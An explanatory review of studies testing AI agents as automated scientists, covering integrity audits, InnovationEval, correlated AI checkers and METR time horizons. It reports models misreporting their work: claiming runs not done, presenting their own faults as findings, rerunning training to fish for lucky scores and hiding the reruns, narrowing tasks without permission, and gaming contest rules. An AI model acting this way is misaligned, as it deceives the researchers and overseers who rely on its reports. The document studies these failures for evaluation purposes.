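The researchers disagree about why the agents failed to recover after their first ideas failed. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame epistemic lock-in, meaning the agents could no longer take in evidence against the path they had chosen. If the problem was lock-in, a fresh agent given the same question and a list of failed approaches might do better, but if it was a lack of creativity, the fresh agent would run out of ideas too. The runs cannot distinguish between these explanations because the agents hardly ever started over.

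The core team, known for its view that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely in the near future, chose the questions and interpreted the logs. It discloses this view, recruited collaborators who did not all share it, and released reviews and logs so that others can check its interpretation. AI as Normal Technology adds that the team would like to include people who disagree with it in the core group for future studies.

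It also raises the question of how much these failures would slow down AI research if agents can speed up the rest. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives a way to think about this. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If half of the work becomes 100 times faster, the whole project becomes only about twice as fast. Nobody knows how much of AI research is as open-ended as these two questions, or whether companies could make rapid progress by concentrating on the parts with a clear score.

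### ResearchGym

ResearchGym, a benchmark from February 2026, lies between a shadow evaluation and a contest with a fixed metric. As Kirgis and colleagues describe it, an agent has to develop new methods for the problems in five recent papers. It receives the data, baselines and testing code, but not the papers' own methods. In one run, an agent beat the solution in a conference paper, but most runs fell short.

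So an agent can sometimes find a better method than the published one, but not reliably. The test is also easier than a shadow evaluation in that a program scores the result, so the agent doesn't have to decide what would count as evidence. The personas agent had to decide this itself, and its word counts were a large part of what went wrong.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tests models on its own work, using newer models and a wider range of tasks than the shadow evaluations. The first round, in October 2026, gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A score of 100% means that Epoch would be willing to automate the task.

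*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with an average score of 65% each. The models may have met the easier conditions and missed the ones that matter most, so the score does not mean that they can do 65% of the work. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions, but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, although its own setting had caused them.

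Newer models also fell short of Epoch's standard in the November round, where Hong found a wide gap between the two models that lead Epoch's benchmark index. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models performed at the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

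The averages are a poor measure of progress over time. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops tasks as models master them, the average can stay flat while the amount of work AI can do grows. Agents also fell well short on Epoch's InnovationEval, which asks them to invent a training method. The best attempts achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

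### Which failures recur

The tests differ too much for a strict comparison, but some failures appear with several models and harnesses.

| Failure | Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Models in Epoch's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak experimental design | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poor presentation of the results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Settling too soon on one approach | Yes | No, it kept changing hypotheses | Yes, in November |
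| Stopping with most of the credit unspent | Yes | No, it ran out of credit | Not reported |
| Presenting a fault as a finding | Not in the final papers | Not reported | Yes, GPT-6 Astra in October |

Weak design is the failure with the strongest evidence, since it persists in models released months after Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues also point to an experiment by the AI Village project, in which agents trained a model on an open-ended task and poor choice of data was a main cause of failure.

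The evidence on time and money is more mixed. Like Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 tended to stop early on PostTrainBench, which gives agents a fixed time to improve a small model, and its testers had to prompt it to continue each time. GPT-5.6 Sol's overspending suggests that the underlying problem is dividing a budget sensibly between exploring, testing and writing. A harness that only forbids stopping early would not solve that problem.

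The quality of the first ideas also varies. Experts liked the early hypotheses in the shadow evaluations, and the models in Epoch's October test could suggest good directions, but in November the models mostly reused existing ideas. Epoch's tasks differed from the shadow evaluations, so this doesn't show that newer models have worse ideas.

The models also judge their own work inconsistently. Opus 4.8 repeatedly rejected its own papers, while the models in Epoch's November test preferred their own output to better human work. This may be because the Opus reviewer saw only a finished PDF and had to list weaknesses on a form, whereas a model comparing two pieces of work may favour the one closer to what it would have written.

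## Why do false claims get past a system's own checks?

An AI scientist usually checks its work before finishing, but the check often relies on the same plan, code or assumptions as the work itself. If the shared part is wrong, the work still passes. Two tests published in October 2026 found many false claims that had got past checks in this and other ways. In one, 114 of 135 papers by AI agents failed an integrity check, mostly because the papers did not match the agents' own code and logs. In the other, two models reran experiments in search of lucky scores and left most of the reruns out of their write-ups.

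### Follow-up papers with conditions set in advance

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Ten scientists, mostly current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed the research directions from their own work and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. The papers cover quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry, materials science and machine learning for science, and all the experiments run on computers. About half the directions have no single number to improve. In one, the agent has to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its answer becomes useless, and decide which experiments would show this.

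Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and had to submit a new paper, the code behind it and the logs of its experiments. Lee and colleagues turned the scientists' conditions into two rubrics, or checklists for a grader. One covers the science and the other covers integrity, including a rule that every number in the paper must trace back to an entry in the logs. Claude Opus 5 drafted the instructions and rubrics, and the scientists then made 112 edits. The agents saw all the conditions before they started.

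The agents also had ample resources. They had no time limit and could use the internet, and the six projects that needed GPUs got a machine with eight. Whenever an agent ended its session, the harness restarted it, for up to five rounds, and prompted it to assess its own work and continue if anything was missing.

None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. Only one, by GPT-6 Astra, both passed the integrity check and came with all the necessary files, but it fell short of the scientist's standard. Lee and colleagues sorted the integrity violations into seven kinds, and a paper can have several.

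| Violation | Papers, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match the code | 90 |
| Numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| The agent used test data while developing its method | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports the baseline's results | 15 |
| The agent typed results into the code and presented them as computed | 2 |

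Typing in a made-up result, the crudest kind of fabrication, was rare. The three common violations can be found only by comparing the paper with the code and logs, so a reviewer who reads only the PDF will usually miss them.

The agents differed greatly. For each agent, the table shows how many papers passed every integrity item, how many passed at least 90% of the items, and the share of items passed across all its papers.

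| Model | Passed every item, out of 15 | Passed at least 90% of items, out of 15 | Share of items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% |

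GPT-6 Astra had no cases of the two most common violations. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Epoch AI tested in November, are newer than any of these nine models and may do better still.

### The checker that found 41 of 41 runs

One of Claude Fable 5's projects shows how a careful-looking check can miss a gap. The agent planned to test four families of kernels, a type of mathematical function, at two values of a setting called *n*ₖ. The error then spread as follows:

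1. The plan called for all four families at *n*ₖ = 6 and again at *n*ₖ = 7.
2. The agent wrote a program to launch its experiments, but the program's list included the four families only at *n*ₖ = 7.
3. The program completed everything on its list, which came to 41 runs.
4. The agent wrote a second program to check for missing results. It took the list of expected runs from the launching program, not from the plan.
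5. The checker found 41 results for 41 expected runs and displayed "41/41".

Only 41 of the 45 items in the plan were finished. The checker had no ordinary bug, because the launcher had finished its own list. But the agent took the checker's result as proof that it had finished the plan, and it kept trusting the checker in later reviews. Running the checker again would not have caught the error, and a second agent could have caught it only by going back to the plan.

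Claude Opus 4.8 made a similar mistake in a project on quantum algorithms that had to work on two different chip layouts. The task required results for four test problems on each layout. The agent skipped the runs for two of the problems on the first layout because it had an argument that they would match runs it already had. Its check looked only for results on the second layout, and it recorded a pass for all four problems on both. The argument may well be sound, but the records that the task required did not exist.

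Some false claims do little harm. In another project, the same model wrote that every method had ten runs on each test function, but one baseline had only one. That baseline has no randomness, so every run would have given the same result. A strict grader must still mark the statement as false, and the counts in the table do not distinguish it from a claim that changes a paper's conclusion.

To find out how such errors arise, Lee and colleagues read the full records of 64 papers. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently, for instance by treating a narrow test as proof of a broad claim. In 34, it noticed that it had not met a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of fixing it, and in 21 it reduced the scope of the task without permission. The six papers without lenient checking were all among the 12 in the sample written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

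This audit drew on an earlier batch of 105 papers by seven agents. The batch did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the audit does not show whether these two newest models check themselves more strictly. Claude Opus 5, one of the models under study, labeled the records first. Three of the researchers then judged each of its 192 labels and at first disagreed with one another on 36.

The restarts gave every agent several chances to catch such gaps, but among papers by the same agent, running time had almost no relation to the share of rubric items passed. The slowest agents were also among the weakest. DeepSeek V4 Pro took 19.5 hours on a typical paper, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.9 hours.

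### How far to trust the grading

The grading was strict: a paper failed the integrity check if it missed a single item. Suppose a rubric has 20 items and an agent meets each one independently. An agent that meets 98% of items would pass about 67% of the time (0.98^20), while one that meets 90% would pass about 12% of the time. Small differences in the share of items met can therefore produce large differences in the number of papers that pass. But strictness does not explain the results of the six lowest-scoring agents. They met between 54% and 67% of the items, and none of their 90 papers would have passed even if the threshold had been 90% of items.

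A more awkward problem is that GPT-6 Astra graded the papers and was also one of the models being compared. It graded every paper four times, and an item passed only if at least three gradings passed it. If it was more generous to work done its own way, it could have widened its own lead. Leniency towards its own papers cannot explain why so many of the other models' papers failed, though undue harshness towards those models could have contributed.

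Lee and colleagues compared the judge with human experts who had written the original papers. Each expert read three AI-written follow-ups without knowing which agent had written them. The judge agreed with all 41 of the experts' verdicts on whether a paper had met the goal of the follow-up. It agreed less often about a paper's main weaknesses (83% of the points that the rubrics covered) and its scientific quality (64%). None of the three questions was about whether a paper matched its logs, so the comparison is good evidence for the judge's assessments of the science but only indirect evidence for the count of 114.

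The judge was also fairly consistent. It graded 52 papers four times each and reached the same integrity verdict every time on 86.5% of them, compared with 69.2% when Claude Opus 5.5 was the judge. Its verdict varied on about one paper in seven, so the exact ranking of the top three agents is less certain than the gap between them and the other six.

### InnovationEval

Most violations in *Into the Unknown* could have come from carelessness. But in InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether agents can invent a training method, models did something they had recognised as misleading.

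The test compares the agents' inventions with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method developed by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026). When a model learns to write code by trial and error, it usually receives one number for each attempt, such as a score showing whether the program passed its tests. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as an error message that explains why the program failed. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, without internet access, to invent a method that would beat a strong baseline.

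Owen and Bye report that, on a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But the method made training much slower. When they compared scores after the same training time and excluded gains outside the rules, the figure fell to 15%, and the remaining gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Fable 5 and Sol both overstated their results. When progress stalled, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. The records show that both understood this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns in passing, for only some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them.

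The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They explained at length mechanisms that did very little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work that the models' reasoning had drawn on. Owen and Bye point out that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A reader who checked each sentence would have found few errors and still come away with the wrong impression.

While Epoch was preparing the report, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch expected the task to be easier for them because they no longer had to invent a method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the starting code for the name "SDPO", but its write-up did not credit SDPO or any other earlier method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several failed experiments, and presented as its main novelty a change that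 contributed little to its score. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these attempts matched the original result, so implementing a known idea was also a bottleneck.

InnovationEval shows that a model may recognise a practice as misleading and still use it. It so far covers one research problem, and its main comparison involved one model from each of two companies, so it can't show how often agents fish for scores in general.

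### How much the best of several runs exaggerates

Suppose a training method scores 60% on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between runs. If an agent adds a change that has no effect, ten runs with the change will still average about 60%, but the best of them will typically score around 61.5%. When scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

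| Number of runs | Average height of the best run above the mean, in standard deviations | Chance that the best run beats one run of an equally good baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 98% |

The last column follows from symmetry. If the baseline has one run and the useless change has *n*, each of the *n* + 1 runs is equally likely to be the best, so the change beats the baseline with probability *n*/(*n* + 1).

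Repeating an experiment is good practice when the paper reports all the runs, because their average is more reliable than a single run. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* scores the image-classifier contest on an average of 200 runs, which varies only about 7% as much as a single run (1/√200). Keeping the best run and dropping the rest distorts the result. This may have raised ScientistTwo's results without anyone intending to mislead.

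If a paper reports only the best of many runs, tracing its numbers back to the logs would not expose the omission, because the winning run happened and its score is in the log. A checker would also have to count the runs the paper leaves out and work out what the best of that many runs would score by luck alone.

### Why a second AI check helps less than it seems

An obvious response is to have another model check the work. Suppose each of two checkers passes 20% of bad results. If their mistakes are unrelated, both pass the same bad result 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the chance is higher. Let *q* be the share of bad results that each checker passes, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The share of bad results that both checkers pass is

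*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes. With *q* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.5, the total is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, so 12% of bad results get past both checkers. The second checker removes only 40% of the bad results that got past the first, whereas an independent one would remove 80%.

The errors of real AI judges are often correlated at less than 0.5 but well above zero. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs of ten language-model judges. At that level, two checkers that each pass 20% of bad results would together pass about 7.4%, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate leading models, even between models from different companies. In up to 28% of the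 comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only when the analysis ignored shared errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate, or if they shared a developer or underlying architecture. If the trend with accuracy continues, better checkers will make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

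Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of grader. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort. The cause could be shared training data, unstated grading conventions, or disagreement among the human raters who set the answer key. In the last two cases, some of the "errors" may be faults in the answer key.

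Shared errors matter most when good results are rare. In the earlier search example, where 1% of attempts are good and each check passes 5% of the bad ones, two independent checks raise the good share of accepted results to 80%. If the checks' errors have a correlation of 0.21, that share is only about 45%, and at a correlation of 0.5 it is about 28%.

Adding more checkers may not reduce the share of bad results that get through below a certain level. Suppose that 11% of bad results contain a flaw that no available model can recognise, and that each checker independently passes 10% of the rest. One checker then passes 20% of bad results, and two checkers both pass 12%, the same figures as in the example with a correlation of 0.5. Ten checkers would still all pass 11%. The last eight would add almost nothing, even though unanimous approval from ten checkers would look like strong evidence.

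Checkers may do better if they see different evidence. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which both shadow-evaluation agents had consulted, cannot be trusted in isolation. The study therefore also had reviewers examine the code and logs, and this exposed three kinds of failure. Wang and colleagues cite similar research in which agents' papers did well when reviewers read only the manuscript but worse when they also saw the files behind it, mainly because the experiments lacked rigour. Checking the files helps only if the mistake has not affected them too. A reviewer with full access to Fable 5's code would still have found 41 of 41 runs complete if it had trusted the launcher's list.

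### An audit of 21 systems

Many AI scientists have no independent check. Wang and colleagues audited 21 of them to see which signals determine what a system keeps, what it treats as valid and when it stops. They describe three kinds of "collapse", in which something internal to the system replaces one of their three conditions for scientific closure.

| Kind of collapse | What happens | Systems with a strong form | A partial remedy in one system |
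|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | A single score decides what the system keeps | 17 of 21 | ASI-Evolve pursues three objectives, but combines them into one score |
| Validation | The system reviews itself, or relies on related models or its own benchmark | 15 of 21 | AutoResearchClaw checks that citations are genuine, but not that the claims are |
| Acceptance | The process ends with a score or a paper, and outsiders have no set way to challenge or reuse it | 19 of 21 | The AI Scientist's makers sent papers to a workshop, but the reviews did not feed back into the system |

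Twelve of the systems, including Karpathy's autoresearch, have all three problems in their strong form. The others partly remedy at least one, but none has fully solved any of them.

Wang and colleagues argue that these three problems reinforce one another. A system that pursues one score can check that score itself, so its developers feel little need for outside judges. Once internal approval seems sufficient, they have little reason to give outsiders a way to contest the result. And when the process ends with a score or a finished paper, they have a reason to optimise for whatever makes it look good. Fixing one problem may therefore achieve little. For example, an outside checker changes nothing if the system can ignore its verdict.

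Wang and colleagues call the collapses correctable design choices and reject the idea that these counts show autonomous research is bound to fail in this way. They point to four systems that cannot accept a result without an outside check. A project to formalise a piece of mathematics used both Lean and a supervising mathematician. CRISPR-GPT, which helps to plan gene-editing experiments, needs an expert's approval at critical points. Latent-Y tests its antibody designs in a laboratory, and Robin does the same with its candidate drugs.

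These examples show that a system can have independent validation, though two of the four get it by keeping a person involved. They are less useful for addressing acceptance collapse, for which Wang and colleagues propose solutions but describe no system that has solved the problem. Wang and colleagues left systems of this kind out of the 21 because they wanted to study language-model systems that judge themselves. The high counts therefore apply to one type of design, not to autonomous research as a whole. The audit examined how systems are built and did not measure how many false claims each one produces.

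The results of *Into the Unknown* suggest that the model matters as well as the design of the loop, since changing the model reduced false claims while the surrounding software stayed the same. Four Claude models used the same harness, and three of them failed the integrity check on every paper, while Opus 5.5 passed on four. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also shared a harness, and they passed on six and 11 papers respectively. Yet even GPT-6 Astra failed on four papers, and its perfect record on the most common violations is based on its own grading.

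### Why the shadow evaluations found so little misreporting

The shadow evaluations seem to contradict these findings, because Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation of data or experiments in their agents' final papers. Both of their main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, yet the same model failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown*. Coding agents also produced fabricated or invalid results on most tasks in MLR-Bench, an earlier benchmark.

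Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies, even though two runs are a small sample. With no passes in 15 attempts, the highest plausible true pass rate is about 18%. At that rate, two clean papers in a row would happen about 3% of the time. The studies probably differed in what they counted as misreporting, how they looked for it, or what they gave the agents reason to do.

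Kirgis and colleagues looked for agents that hid or misrepresented something to make a conclusion more attractive, whereas the integrity rubrics of Lee and colleagues cover any mismatch between the paper and the evidence, whatever the reason. The baseline with one run instead of ten would fail the rubrics but pass the standard Kirgis and colleagues used. The missing runs in the "41/41" project might also pass that standard, since the agent apparently believed it had done them.

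The searches also differed. A model that goes through a long list of specific items four times will probably notice small discrepancies that people miss when reading thousands of pages of logs, but it may also raise false alarms. *Into the Unknown* also gave the agents more chances to make false claims. Its instructions listed many required files, runs and comparisons, and an agent could claim to have completed any of them when it had not. A shadow evaluation posed a broad question and let the agent choose its experiments.

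Incentives probably explain much of the contrast between the shadow evaluations and InnovationEval. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both. It honestly reported a negative result in a shadow evaluation that posed an open question about TabPFN. In InnovationEval, where it had a baseline to beat, it reran its experiments until the numbers improved, without disclosing the reruns. An agent in a shadow evaluation could admit that an idea had failed and still have a paper to hand in, whereas in InnovationEval the same admission meant failing the task. This explanation also fits the image-classifier contest, where Fable 5 often began to exploit the rules once it had run out of real improvements. But InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations also differed in their harnesses and research problems, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of having a score to beat.

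Incentives cannot explain everything reported in *Into the Unknown*. In a project on modelling the forces between atoms, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method had missed the target for learning from less data and had done worse than the baseline on all three additional materials. It then centred the paper on those results. An agent can thus be open about disappointing results and still misstate which runs it completed.

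Kirgis and colleagues have released the detailed logs for one of their two questions, so someone could write an integrity rubric for that project and grade the paper as Lee and colleagues graded theirs. If the paper failed many items, the difference between the studies would lie mainly in the standard and the method of checking. If it passed, the task would more likely explain the difference.

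## Why do long projects go wrong even when single steps are reliable?

A mistake that gets past a system's checks can spoil everything built on it, and a long project gives such mistakes more chances to occur. The simplest model of this is a chain of *n* steps that must all succeed. If each step independently fails with probability *e*, and the system catches and repairs a share *r* of the failures, the chain succeeds with probability

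(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*n*

If each step is 99% reliable and no errors are repaired, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99^100, or 37%. If the system repairs 90% of its errors, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and the chance that all 100 end up correct rises to about 90%.

| Share of errors repaired | All of 100 steps succeed | All of 1,000 steps succeed | Length at which success falls to 50% |
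|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 steps |
| 90% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

In this formula, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% has the same effect as repairing 90% of the errors. Real projects differ from the formula in ways that make repair more important.

Many steps in a project don't affect its conclusion. If only 20 of 100 steps do, and each step is 99% reliable, the chance of getting all 20 right without repair is about 82%. Errors also cluster. Suppose an agent still averages one error per 100 steps, but its errors come in groups of ten with a common cause. About 90% of 100-step projects would then contain no errors. The rest would be hard to repair, because wrong results with the same cause tend to agree with one another, as in Claude Fable 5's "41/41" check.

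A project can also recover from failed steps, and research depends on this. About 97% of the changes that Karpathy's autoresearch tried failed, but they did little harm because its test caught nearly all of them. In the warm-up example, by contrast, the badly tuned baseline spoils the conclusion if nobody notices it. Errors take less work to fix when the agent finds them early. Fixing the baseline before the main runs takes an hour of tuning, but fixing it after the paper is written means repeating most of the project.

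### METR's time horizon

Nobody can count the steps in a real task, so METR measures length by how long people take. A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time of the tasks that it completes half the time. METR estimates it as follows:

1. People with the right skills attempt a large set of software tasks. The average time of the successful attempts is the task's length, and METR estimates a length for tasks that nobody completed.
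2. The model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve in which the model's chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time rises.
4. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the horizon and *β* sets how steeply the curve falls, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

A model with a horizon of 12 hours would complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time if *β* = 1. The 12 hours measure the difficulty of a task, and the model itself may take far more or less time.

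The length of tasks that AI models can complete has grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast a median of 24 hours for the best model at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

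Kinniment and colleagues add in the update's title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This was already a problem in March, when Opus 4.6 had completed so many of METR's tasks that the 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set contained few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person. The November update added longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

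The growth rate is better established than the horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon estimated at 40 hours could be 17 or 92. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that remains untested.

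The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people can add different amounts of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with human completion time. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Moving from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

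### From well-specified tasks to open research

A model with a horizon of one work week cannot necessarily do a week of any research, because most of METR's tasks have a definite end point that software can check. An open question has no agreed completion time, since people abandon some projects and change the question in others. Training may widen the gap between performance on checkable tasks and on open questions. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

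Extrapolating to longer projects is also risky. For a model with a 40-hour horizon and a project that would take a person 400 hours, METR's type of curve with *β* = 1 gives a 9% chance of success. The chain model, in which the risk of failure is the same in every hour, gives 2^−10, or 0.1%. Both curves pass through 50% at 40 hours, so knowing the horizon isn't enough to choose between them.

OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to verify. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons at 80% reliability. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks, and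 the companies did not use METR's tasks. Still, the gap is in the direction one would expect if unclear goals and missing context make work harder.

Judgement is improving too, though it is less clear how fast. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models are "borderline above the bar" on METR's task of designing new evaluations, while models a year ago were clearly below it. But according to the same article, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, which is hard to reconcile with that rating unless a design can pass the bar without being useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

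### Four attempts at a paper

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) shows how individual errors spread through a project. Its pipeline had six agents, all running Gemini 2.5 Pro, and little other software. The first combined two published papers into an idea, the second turned the idea into testable hypotheses, and the third planned the experiments. The fourth judged the results, the fifth decided what to revise after a failure, and the sixth outlined the paper. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the experiments and wrote the text using Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The agents shared information through files in a common folder.

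People picked four ideas in machine learning, after asking the authors of the original papers about them. Three of the four attempts failed.

| Idea | Outcome | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Teach AI players to cooperate with partners they have not met | Failed while running the experiments | Drift from the plan, reliance on habits from training |
| Plan ahead with a learned simulator of an unpredictable environment | Failed when judging the results | Drift from the plan, weak experimental design |
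| Train such a simulator to match how images look instead of their exact pixels | Failed when judging the results | Drift from the plan, reliance on habits from training |
| Detect jailbreaks by how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning | Accepted at Agents4Science 2025 | Reliance on habits from training, lost context |

Agents4Science was a new venue that required AI systems as first authors. It accepted 48 of 254 submissions, including this paper, which reported that the detection method fails. People edited the paper in two rounds with Claude Code, partly to tone down its claims.

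Drift from the plan often began with an ordinary obstacle. The second idea depended on joining a simulator called STORM to a planner that searches a tree of possible actions. Training reached a time limit after 1% of its steps. Claude Code then rewrote the training program around a simpler standard method and described the change as more efficient, but the new program no longer tested the idea. In the third project, an error in the baseline, a system called Dreamer, led to one simplification after another, and nobody fixed the original error. That plan was also unsound from the start because it assumed a fixed set of recorded data, but Dreamer has to learn by interacting with its environment.

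The coding agent lost context gradually. While writing code, it made up training settings instead of using those in the plan, so experiments ran under different conditions. It also called functions from earlier in the project with the wrong inputs and calculated some measures inconsistently. When writing the paper, it relied on the most recent files and skipped the original idea and hypotheses, so the draft read like a list of experiments without a reason for doing them.

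The pipeline had an agent for recovering from failures, but it seldom ran because people stopped most of the failed experiments themselves. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the system could have repaired its errors, though it provides a good deal about how they begin. It also covered only four ideas, too few to show how common each problem is, and Trehan and Chopra did not test their remedies in controlled experiments.

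The models are old by now. Trehan and Chopra cite a horizon of two hours and 40 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a leading model in November 2025, compared with about a work week a year later. Newer models may well handle library versions and time limits better, but Claude Opus 4.8 still drifted from instructions and failed to backtrack in the shadow evaluations.

### What notes keep and lose

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long project the harness has to move information into files and summaries. Trehan and Chopra told Claude Code to end each session with a log of the work completed, the decisions made and their reasons, and the files changed. It had to add each log as a new entry, without shortening or overwriting the old ones. The logs helped later sessions continue the work, but as files accumulated, the right one became hard to find.

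A summary can also keep a conclusion but omit the evidence against it. In one attempt, Claude Code reported that its hypothesis was validated, although the experiment had used only a dummy reward signal. Trehan and Chopra traced such false successes to the evaluating agent, which had read the reports written during the experiment instead of the raw logs. In the warm-up example, a later session that sees only the note "warm-up helps" can build on the result but can't discover that the baseline was badly tuned.

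According to *EvoSCM* (2026), an agent's current beliefs are usually scattered across its reasoning, experimental records and memory summaries, which makes it hard to connect a hypothesis with the results for and against it. When a prediction fails, the agent then has no clear way to tell which belief to change.

### Do better answers rest on evidence?

*AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) tests whether an agent can trace what it knows to what it has seen. It uses Outer Wilds, a video game in which the player explores a small solar system that resets after about 22 minutes. Only the player's knowledge carries over, and most progress depends on it. For example, the player can pass an electrical barrier only after learning that jellyfish insulate against electricity.

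The agent kept records linked to its recorded play. After each of eight loops, it answered the same 164 questions about the game and had to cite when and where it had learned each answer. Two AI judges decided whether each answer was correct and whether the cited images supported it.

With GPT-6.1 Sol as the planner, correct answers rose from 24 to 44. The cited evidence supported only 26 or 30 of the 44, depending on the judge. By the stricter judge's count, the evidence supported all four correct answers about location, two of the six about the game's story, and none of the three about timing.

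The agent may have guessed an unsupported answer or recalled it from training, since the game dates from 2019 and has a public wiki. It may also have seen the evidence but failed to cite it properly, because it could give at most three pieces per answer. The difference hardly matters in a game with an answer key, but in research no one can tell a correct guess from a wrong one without checking the evidence.

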